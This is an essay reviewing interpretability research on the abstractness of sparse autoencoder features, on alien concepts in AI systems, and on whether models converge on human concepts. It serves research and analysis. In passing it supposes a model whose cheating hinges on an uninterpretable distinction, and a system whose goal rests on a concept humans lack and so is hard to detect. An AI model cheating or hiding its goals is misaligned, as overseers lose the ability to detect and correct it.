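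If all the influence comes from one token, its share is 1, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$ the nonlocality is 0 bits. If it comes equally from 32 tokens, each share is $1/32$, and the sum is $32 \times \tfrac{1}{32} \times 5 = 5$ bits. The windows are usually 128 tokens long, so the maximum is 7 bits. Different patterns can have the same score. A feature that gets half its influence from one token and the rest equally from 64 others scores 4 bits, and so does one that depends equally on 16 tokens.

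In the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores about 1 bit, one for relative clauses about 3 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty about 5 bits. If the casino-and-healthcare pair represents the topic of the passage, whatever it is, both features should also score high.

Nonlocality can also distinguish neurons that token entropy can't, such as one that only detects full stops and one that counts sentences. The sentence-counting neuron should have higher nonlocality because the count depends on earlier text.

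The ranking of features by nonlocality is fairly stable across different kinds of text for Gemma 2 2B, but for Llama 3 8B it depends quite a lot on the text. Lin and colleagues compared encyclopedia articles, school maths problems and Python code, and found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.92 for Gemma and between 0.40 and 0.61 for Llama. Correcting for random variation in the examples raised the Llama correlations only to between 0.53 and 0.67.

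### Testing whether a feature tracks more than words

To show that nonlocality is related to abstraction, Lin and colleagues needed another way to tell which features are abstract. They borrowed one from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Earlier researchers had found "reasoning features" by looking for those more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break down", and a feature could just be responding to those.

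Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has a fixed part, tied to a cue such as "wait", and a part that varies with how the reasoning is worded and organized. Suppose the cue has strength 1 in a single direction, and the varying part has a total length of about 1 spread over 100 directions, or roughly 0.1 in each. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the best code reduces every component by 0.5 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. This leaves the cue at half strength and almost always removes the varying part. An SAE may therefore capture the cue word but not the reasoning, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions.

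They require a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive when other text merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

For the second condition, they use token injection. They take the 100 features that best separate reasoning from other text and find the words that activate each one most. They then insert a few of these words into ordinary passages of 64 tokens and measure the change as an effect size:

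$$d = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{z}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

where the bars mark average activity and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. If average activity rises from 2 to 6 and $s$ is 5, then $d = 0.8$. They call a feature token-driven if $d$ is at least 0.8, and context-dependent if $d$ is below 0.2 or the change could easily be chance. Features between these limits are partially or weakly token-driven. In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the features were token-driven to some degree.

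Next, the language model Gemini 3 Pro put the context-dependent features through a harder test. It generated a hypothesis about what each feature responds to, then tried to show that the feature didn't track reasoning. It wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature strongly. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half the highest activity seen on real reasoning, and a paraphrase did if activity fell below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and usually needed only one or two. It classified none of the 248 features tested as genuine reasoning features.

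This is good evidence that the earlier labels were wrong, but weaker evidence that the models have no concept of reasoning, since Ma and colleagues point out that the concept could be spread over many features. Every feature failed the test, so the result also doesn't show that a genuine reasoning feature would pass.

### How well nonlocality agrees with these tests

Lin and colleagues repeated the injection test on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In a randomly chosen pair of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer. (This probability is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%.) Nonlocality also had a rank correlation of about −0.4 with $d$, so features with high nonlocality tended to be harder to activate with isolated words. But the two groups overlapped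 a lot. Even in the layer that separated them best, their average nonlocalities were 4.19 and 4.71 bits.

For paraphrases, they used their own version of the test, which measures how much of a feature's activity survives a paraphrase and subtracts how much survives when the same words are shuffled. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on the original passage, 2 on unrelated text (the baseline), 8 on the paraphrase and 4 on the shuffled words. The paraphrase keeps $(8-2)/(10-2) = 0.75$ of the activity above the baseline and the shuffled version keeps 0.25, so the score is 0.5. Across 96 features, this score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality. The relationship is probably real, but it's too weak to predict how a particular feature will behave.

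Nonlocality was more revealing in an audit of 25 features that other researchers had selected to help a model refuse disguised harmful requests. Of these, 21 had zero nonlocality because they were active almost exclusively at the very start of the prompt. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of safe responses to disguised requests from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four left it at 50%. The steering apparently worked without detecting harm, although it was natural to assume that features chosen for this purpose recognized harmful intent.

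This is a useful warning against inferring what a feature represents from the effect of steering with it. But it is weaker evidence for the measure, because a feature active on the first token has no earlier text to depend on, so its score must be zero, and because listing the positions where each feature was active would also have revealed the problem.

Lin and colleagues also steered the reasoning model with the 20% of features that had the highest nonlocality, which raised its score on a set of maths problems by 4.6 percentage points. Steering with the lowest 20% raised the score by 3.8 points, and steering with a random selection raised it by 3.6, so most of the gain did not depend on nonlocality. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, steering with the features highest in nonlocality did not meaningfully improve on the unsteered model. The researchers present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

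### Is the measure independent of people?

Lin and colleagues describe nonlocality as label-free and independent of language models. This is true of the formula, which needs only a model, an SAE and some text. But it measures how much context a feature depends on, not what the feature means.

They give the hypothetical example of two features about "beauty", one active on the word itself and the other on any description of a beautiful scene. The first would score near zero and the second much higher. Gemma 2 2B has real cases like this. A feature labelled "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" scores 5.09 bits, while another, labelled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", scores 1.44. However, a feature for "Robert" and one for smoking and its effects on health both have low scores.

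Lin and colleagues take this to mean that similar concepts can require different amounts of context. That seems right, and it suggests that labels leave out a real difference. It also means that nonlocality misses one kind of abstraction, which is grouping different words by what they have in common. A feature for phrases about quality, reliability or suitability does this with many words but scores only 1.50 bits. A feature that tracked whether a passage contained an odd number of commas could score very high because it would depend on the whole passage, though few people would call it a deep concept.

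The choice of SAE can also affect what such measures find. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted features that respond to a single word and its variants, which are among the least abstract features possible. They found 46 times as many in one family of SAEs as in another, on two models of similar size. The models also differed, but the researchers attribute part of the gap to a technical conversion that altered the second family's activations. Comparing abstraction scores across SAEs is therefore risky, even when the scores don't use labels.

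Other measures that don't use words also start from a person's idea of what abstraction looks like. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains some features to stay similar from one token to the next, on the assumption that a passage's topic changes more slowly than its words. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) objects that conceptual features are often active at scattered positions rather than on consecutive tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that SAEs trained this way still learn to reconstruct one token at a time, which encourages them to keep surface details. Each paper could be right about some concepts.

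Researchers also use human judgment to check whether a measure works. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classifies features with a rule based only on the model's and the SAE's weights, but validates the rule using its authors' own inspection of features and classifications by Llama 3 70B. Nonlocality's injection test depends on people's division of text into reasoning and non-reasoning, and its paraphrase test depends on a language model's judgment that two passages mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues also compared the nonlocality scores with written labels and list human judgments as part of their validation.

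This matters most for features that track distinctions people don't draw. A paraphrase preserves what people consider the meaning, but it may well remove such a distinction and so switch the feature off. The test would then classify the feature as superficial. If the feature's nonlocality were high, the disagreement would count as a failure of the nonlocality measure, even though the error was in the test. Agreement with these tests is therefore evidence that nonlocality works for concepts people already have, but it doesn't show how well nonlocality works for other concepts.

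## What it means for a concept to be alien

Researchers use the word "alien" both for unfamiliar concepts that people could be taught and for concepts that people could never understand.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses a diagram of two overlapping circles that Kim had drawn in 2022 and Schut and colleagues in 2023. One circle, $M$, contains a machine's concepts, and the other, $H$, contains human ones. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains the concepts they share. $H \setminus M$ contains the human concepts that the machine lacks, and $M \setminus H$ contains the machine concepts that people lack.

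Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the overlap is smaller than it looks. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, such as *sentiment*$_M$, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in systematic ways. The size of the overlap therefore depends on how much disagreement one tolerates. If the machine and a person classify 3% of reviews differently, they share the concept at a tolerance of 5% but not at 1%.

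Whether a concept is alien also depends on whether $H$ contains only the concepts people have now or all those they could learn. Here $H$ contains only the concepts people have now, so $M \setminus H$ includes concepts people could learn as well as any they couldn't.

### From a missing word to an untranslatable concept

Some concepts are familiar to people who have no word for them. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. English has no single word for it, but most English speakers know the feeling, so the concept already belongs to $H$.

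Other concepts are unfamiliar but easy to learn. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have started to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and other records for the cause, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The most innocuous explanation is an undetected disease. Doctors have learned to recognize many new diseases, and could probably learn this one from a set of cases.

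Some concepts may be learnable only by experts, or only over a long time. Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts from AlphaZero to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues call these concepts "alien, but learnable", which is a contradiction if "alien" means that people can't learn them. They explain the choice of grandmasters with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that teaching can only help a learner reach what is slightly beyond their current ability. By that reasoning, a beginner would need years of chess before learning these concepts.

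Finally, a concept may be untranslatable, and only this last kind of concept is alien. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that makes maps and is free to improve its own methods. It adopts projections that people find less and less natural, merges spatial, temporal and political relations into one scheme, and uses symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another. Eventually nobody can read the maps or translate them into anything readable.

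Description length can express the difference. Let $\mathcal{B}_T$ be all the states of background knowledge that a person could reach within time $T$, with whatever help is available. The shortest description they could ever work with in that time has length

$$A_T(c) = \min_{B \in \mathcal{B}_T} K(c \mid B)$$

$A_T(c)$ is small for *gezelligheid* even at $T = 0$. It might be small for the new disease after an afternoon, and for AlphaZero's concepts after a beginner has studied them for twenty years. A concept is alien to a person if $A_T(c)$ is still unmanageable when $T$ is a lifetime. Whether a concept is alien or just slow to learn therefore depends on the person and on how long they have.

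Successfully teaching someone a concept shows that it isn't alien, but failing to teach it shows very little, because a better teacher might succeed. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet understood the general concept behind the move. That concept could be learnable or alien, or the move may have been good without any general concept behind it.

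### A name is not enough

The formula has a loophole. Suppose the AI system flashes a red light whenever it detects its new category, and people define "gloobish" as "whatever makes the red light flash". Anyone who can see the light can then sort every case correctly from a one-word description without knowing what gloobish things have in common.

Cappelen and Dever, who invented the word, call this *semantic deference*. They compare it to defining "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, which doesn't help someone who can't read Greek. People want *metasemantic deference*, in which "gloobish" comes to mean the property itself and the machine only explains how the word got its meaning. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in this way, because deferring to someone may involve respecting their greater knowledge, and an AI system may have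 no knowledge in the relevant sense.

Someone who has adequately learned a concept must therefore be able to apply it without consulting the machine. This requirement is reasonable, but it can be met to different degrees. A description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows, even though it leaves out much of it, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could understand a machine's concepts through similar partial matches. "Violated expectation" would partially match Pierucci and colleagues' imagined feature in this way. Whether the match was adequate would depend on what someone wanted to use it for.

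### Ability, goals and opacity

An AI system can be strange without using alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues discuss several ways this can happen, starting with ability. A chess program can beat every human player by searching millions of positions for a checkmate, which is a concept people already understand. A system might also propose scientific ideas that no research community was likely to think of, but that scientists could understand as soon as they heard them.

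A system can have an alien goal without having alien concepts. If its only goal were to make paperclips, that goal would be thoroughly inhuman, but anybody could describe it. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that such a system would need paperclips in its model of the world to have the goal at all. A system could also have a goal defined by a concept that people lack, which would make the goal much harder to detect.

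Ordinary opacity means that researchers don't know what is going on inside a model, often because they haven't found the right place to look. A familiar concept such as refusal is opaque in this sense until somebody locates it. Researchers might know where an alien concept is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what distinction it draws. But a concept isn't alien just because researchers know all this and have no label for it. Sun and colleagues were in roughly that position with the casino-and-healthcare pair, and the most likely explanation, a register for the current topic, is easy to understand.

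### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts in much the same way. They write $C_M$ and $C_H$ for the concepts of the machine and the human interpreter, and place the alien ones, $C_A$, in the part that the machine doesn't share:

$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

A concept belongs to $C_A$ only if it matters to the model's computation and is effectively impossible to translate into human terms. Concepts that people could grasp with effort, or with a good translation or explanation, don't count.

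Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability may be fundamentally flawed if this set is large or important. They therefore propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything that matters to how an intelligence behaves, provided that the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, humans can understand most of what matters. A network has implicit explanatory knowledge, roughly, when it has learned a general method and not just memorized answers. An explanatory complexity class would be a group of intelligences able to understand and explain one another, much as one general-purpose computer can simulate another.

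The strong form allows people as much time as they need, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. It would be true even if nobody could understand an advanced model without all of these.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the truth of the principle. They present it as a conjecture and ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They take it seriously because interpretability needs at least the weak form to be true, but that need is not evidence for the principle.

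The principle is also hard to assess because nobody has defined the complexity class. If the class contained only the intelligences that humans can understand, the strong form would be true by definition, and we still wouldn't know whether the next model belongs to the class. For the weak form, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the share of variance explained, but an explanation that covered 99% of the variance could leave out the one distinction that determines when a model cheats.

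Interpretability may not need even weak optimism, which is better seen as a condition for understanding models nearly completely. If people could understand only a quarter of what matters in a model, research on that quarter could still be useful. The "code error" feature helps to explain some of Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour, whatever the model's other features turn out to be.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

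The physicist David Deutsch, whose work Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on, gives an argument for optimism in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He starts from the claim that all thinking is computation. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, so he concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can. The only limits are speed and memory, and technology can equalize both.

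The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a related argument from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper already do. If no such aid could help, the world would not be explicable, and Deutsch considers believing that equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

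The second half of this reply is too hasty. An explanation that a machine could use and a person couldn't would be frustrating but not supernatural. One commenter on the post also points out that we can't check whether humans can explain everything, because we wouldn't be able to think of the exceptions.

The first half depends on memory. Commenters object that only a machine with unlimited memory is universal, and that limited memory restricts which theories a person can entertain. Another commenter answers that people can always make more memory when they need it. But a person with enough paper can carry out a computation without understanding it. A language model with 2 billion parameters performs roughly 4 billion additions and multiplications per token. Someone who did one of these every second without a break would need about 127 years to produce a single token, and would still have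 no idea why the model chose it.

External memory works best when people can divide a problem into parts and understand each part separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues required that features be separately understandable in this way. External memory may not help with a concept that depends on thousands of things at once.

Deutsch could answer that thinking means creating explanations, not blindly following steps, and that people can create them too. That is fair, but it narrows the argument to explanations. A language model may use a distinction simply because it improves predictions, without anything Deutsch would call an explanation. People might then understand why the model learned the distinction and still be unable to draw it themselves.

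Deutsch gives a decent reason to think that few explanations would be beyond a civilization with unlimited time and excellent tools. This is a claim about $A_T(c)$ when $T$ is enormous. Researchers who have a month to examine a model before its release could still face concepts that are alien in practice.

### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues argue that there is plenty of room for concepts outside $H$. They define $M$ as the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ as the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The rest is

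$$X = M \setminus H$$

and they call its members *xeno-representations*. They say that they mean concepts humans are incapable of representing. But their definition requires only that no adequate human concept is available, and AlphaZero's chess concepts might have met that condition until the grandmasters learned them. A xeno-representation could therefore be merely unfamiliar.

The argument itself is short:

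1. At any point in its computation, a network is in some state $z$, which is a list of activations. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all possible states. A property is any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, such as the states in which a refusal feature is active.
2. Every description is a finite string of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet. It is possible to number all such strings, so there are only countably many, and they pick out a set $\mathcal{D}$ of at most countably many properties.
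3. If activations can take infinitely many values, $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite. Cantor's theorem then implies that the set of all its subsets, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$, is uncountable.
4. So $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z}) \setminus \mathcal{D}$ is not empty, and some properties have no description.

Cantor's diagonal method can be used to build a property that no description fits. List the descriptions as $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and pair each $d_i$ with a different state $z_i$. Let $P$ contain $z_i$ exactly when the property described by $d_i$ doesn't. $P$ then differs from each described property at the paired state, so no description on the list fits it.

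The proof is valid, but it shows only that each language cannot express some property, not that there is a property no language can express. The previous paragraph described $P$ in a richer language that can talk about the two lists. An alien concept would have to remain inexpressible however much people extended their language, and the theorem gives no example of such a concept.

Real networks also store numbers with finite precision, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A network with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ properties, and we can describe any of them by listing the states that have it, so the problem is the length of the descriptions. GPT-2's 768 activations, at 7 bits each, have $2^{5376}$ possible states, or about $10^{1618}$. Fewer than $2^n$ descriptions are shorter than $n$ bits, so nearly all of the properties need descriptions of about $10^{1618}$ bits.

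However, the model can't use those properties either. GPT-2's smallest version has about 124 million parameters, which take up roughly 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. The parameters, together with a note of where to look in the network, completely describe any property it computes. The model can therefore use only the tiny fraction of properties that have descriptions of around 2 billion bits or less. A feature that is a single direction needs only 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at the same precision, which is about three times the 4,200 bits of a 300-word explanation.

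Reading those 768 numbers wouldn't tell anyone what the feature means. A concept can have a short, exact description that is useless to a person, and counting descriptions doesn't address this problem.

A property can also exist without the model using it. Pierucci and colleagues themselves count something inside a model as a representation only if it tracks a regularity across contexts and contributes reproducibly to what the model computes. The same condition applies to one of their stranger examples, the point halfway between *love* and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents the two as vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$, the point $\tfrac{1}{2}z_A + \tfrac{1}{2}z_B$ certainly exists, but it is of interest only if the model does something systematic there.

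Pierucci and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether trained models contain xeno-representations, and they propose a programme for finding them. Their counting argument therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how many there are. Their discussion of artificial senses is more suggestive. An electronic nose represents a smell as the responses of an array of gas sensors over time. A network trained on those signals could learn useful distinctions that people have no natural category for, though chemists might learn to understand them.

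*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects AGI's concepts to differ most from human ones in physics and mathematics. People may already use the best features for identifying what they call a dog, whereas physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times. This is plausible, but it is mainly a reason to expect concepts that take a long time to learn. A modern physicist would have had great trouble explaining electronics to people in the year 500, yet students now learn it routinely.

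### Davidson's objection

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. If a language belonged to a wholly different scheme, we could translate no significant part of it, and it is hard to see how we could tell that it was a language.

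Davidson looks for a test other than translatability of whether a system of sentences expresses a conceptual scheme, rather than stipulating that untranslatable noises aren't speech. He considers whether the system organizes experience or fits the evidence, but he thinks these ideas reduce to the requirement that its sentences be mostly true. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable".

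He then argues that we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. He relies on a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski, that a theory of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences $s$, a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into our own language. For the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß", $p$ is "snow is white". If no translation exists, there is nothing to put in place of $p$.

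A chain of translators wouldn't avoid the problem. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian. But we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and our only evidence would be our own translation of what they told us. Researchers would be in a similar position if they relied on a model they understood to explain one they didn't.

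This is a serious objection to the idea of a wholly alien mind, but a much weaker one to individual alien concepts. Davidson accepts that one language may have simple predicates that match nothing in another, and that we can make sense of such local failures because translation succeeds elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires only local failures. Language models are also a favourable case for translation, since they learn mostly from human writing and share many concepts with us.

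Davidson denies that partial failure of translation gives a clear meaning to the idea of different conceptual schemes, because nothing forces us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, they may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. Similarly, a feature that is active on dogs and some wolves could be a poor detector of dogs or a good detector of something else. A researcher who assumes that the model shares our concepts will record the wolves as errors.

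Cappelen and Dever add that Davidson's method of interpretation may not be usable on AI systems at all, because it depends on a speaker's beliefs and desires, and AI systems may not have any. Interpretability researchers also have a source of evidence unavailable to Davidson's interpreter, because they can change a model's activations and observe the result. They can therefore show that a distinction affects behaviour before anyone has translated it.

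A pattern that nobody can interpret might not be a concept. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are. Something has to distinguish an alien concept from a meaningless physical pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activations to represent a property $Z$. The activations must carry information about $Z$, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the model mistakes an input for one that has $Z$. Researchers check the first condition with a probe, which needs examples labelled for $Z$. To check the third, they need to know whether the input really has $Z$. Both checks are difficult if nobody can recognize $Z$, and an intervention alone shows only that the model uses the pattern for something.

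Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, would set a higher standard. He reserves the word "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one without names and predicates, or one whose statements don't have truth conditions. A category as odd as grue wouldn't qualify just for being odd, even if people could never learn it in practice, because it would still be an ordinary predicate. He believes languages with a different structure are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing.

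Unusual output would be poor evidence of an alien concept. A language could contain the sentence "Socrates Plato" and use it to express the familiar thought that Socrates is identical to Plato. Conversely, a model could produce ordinary English sentences whose underlying structure was unlike that of any human language. Eklund regards this possibility as speculative, but it means that fluent English does not prove that a model's concepts are ours.

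## Whether capable systems converge on human concepts

If every capable learner arrived at the concepts people already have, judging models by human standards would do little harm. A feature that nobody could label would then usually be noise, a mixture, or a familiar concept with a bad description. The best-known argument for this kind of convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. It consists of three claims:

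1. The world has low-dimensional summaries. Most of the detail in one part of the world makes no difference to distant parts, so a few numbers carry nearly everything that helps to predict them. For example, an astronomer working out a planet's orbit can treat the star as a point with a mass.
2. A wide variety of minds find these summaries and use them.
3. Ordinary human concepts, such as *tree*, are among them.

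Even if all three claims are true, they imply only that a capable machine will have our concepts, so $H \setminus M$ is small. The machine could still have many concepts that we lack. Interpretability researchers also need $M \setminus H$ to be small, which requires the further, less plausible claim that people have already found nearly all the useful summaries.

### Natural latents and the biased die

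A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Once someone knows $\Lambda$, in other words, $X_1$ tells them nothing more about $X_2$. The other condition is redundancy:

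$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, either observable alone reveals $\Lambda$ completely.

One of their examples is 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, where $X_1$ is the first 500 rolls and $X_2$ the last 500. For simplicity, suppose the die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six half the time. If you know which, the first 500 rolls don't help you predict the rest, so "fair or loaded" satisfies mediation. A fair die gives about 83 sixes in 500 rolls and the loaded one about 250, so you can also tell almost certainly from either half which die it is. "Fair or loaded" is therefore a natural latent, to a very good approximation. The full list of the first 500 rolls also satisfies mediation,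 trivially, but it isn't a natural latent because nobody could recover it from the last 500.

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain the rolls with different latents, as long as each latent satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

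Any latent that mediates between the two halves must reveal whatever each half reveals on its own. Each half reveals whether the die is loaded, so Bob's latent must reveal it too. Conversely, Bob could use either the first 500 rolls or the last 500 as his latent. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, then each half must determine hers, which is the redundancy condition.

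The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, flip it 1,000 times, note whether heads or tails was more common, and do the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who knows the results of the second batch has an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias instead has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

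This guarantee of translation has limits. Natural latents don't always exist. For example, two sisters' heights are related because sisters share genes and an upbringing. Those shared causes mediate between the heights, but nobody could work them out from one sister's height alone, so they aren't a natural latent. The agents also have to make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into observables. A system that predicts some things much better than people do would fail the prediction requirement for those things.

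The guarantee also doesn't require Bob to compute Alice's concept. If his latent is the raw list of 500 rolls, her concept is a function of it because the sixes can be counted, but Bob may never count them. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that mediate, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. If Bob has an additional latent that isn't natural, nothing ensures that Alice can express it.

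Like David Lewis, Wentworth looks for naturalness in the world rather than in anyone's vocabulary. His account improves on Lewis's because someone could check the two conditions, at least in small cases, without a list of perfectly natural properties.

### Senses, aims and the level of capability

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Similarly, a tarantula couldn't form the concept of Bulgaria, no matter how many history lectures it was exposed to.

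In the post's most interesting example, two agents differ only in their goals. They play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, in which they can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. Both see the whole grid and must keep their programs short. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. The first will probably develop a concept of the top half and the second a concept of the rim, and neither concept is useful to the other agent.

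A reply to the post defends the hypothesis by limiting it to systems with fairly general capabilities. It argues that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow or weak agent uses some of them, depending on its senses and aims, while a fully general agent needs nearly all. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

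This deals well with the cameras. The pixel game's grid starts in a random state, so one part of it carries no information about another, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarize. The game shows that a system's aims can give it concepts where there are no natural ones, but not that aims would override natural concepts where they exist. A model could still acquire concepts that people lack in this way. Developers train language models to predict how arbitrary web pages continue, a task people don't normally have, and some distinctions may be useful only for that.

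The reply also weakens the hope that human standards are enough. If people use only some of the natural abstractions, and more capable systems use more of them, then a system more capable than people should have natural concepts that are unfamiliar to people. Wentworth expects that, until machines have enough hardware to use concepts that don't fit in a human brain, people could learn nearly all of them, much as someone who had never seen snow would immediately recognize it as a kind of thing. So the hypothesis gives more reason to doubt that there are many alien concepts (those people couldn't learn even with time and help) than to doubt that there are unfamiliar ones.

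The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the right concepts and rely on confused ones. As models approach human level, he suggests, their concepts become clearer and more recognizable. Beyond that level, their concepts would become unfamiliar again as the models find distinctions that work better than ours.

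If Olah is right, a feature that nobody can interpret could come from a model that is too weak or one that is too strong, and we couldn't tell which from the feature alone. "Human level" also differs between subjects, so a model could be past the peak in one field and still approaching it in another. Olah offered the conjecture without measurements, and most tests of convergence since then have used everyday pictures and words. There may be little room to do better than people on these, so agreement there is weak evidence about subjects in which a system surpasses us.

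### Agreement between networks

The most prominent evidence for convergence comes from comparing models with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and models are recovering the reality that casts them.

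Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, asks whether two models consider the same things similar. For each of $n$ inputs, one finds the $k$ other inputs whose activations are closest to it in model $A$, does the same in model $B$, and calculates the average overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \right|$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in model $A$. If two models share three of the ten nearest neighbours of every input, the score is 0.3. Since only the neighbours matter, the method can compare a vision model that sees pictures with a language model that reads their captions.

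Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as close together. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although neither kind was trained on the other's data. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

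However, agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. With ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01, so the models agree about sixteen times as often as chance but still disagree on more than eight neighbours in ten. Longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement, so some of the gap comes from details missing from the captions.

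Larger models can also look more alike for purely statistical reasons, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. Some measures give unrelated activations a higher score when the activations have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

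$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 therefore becomes 0.14.

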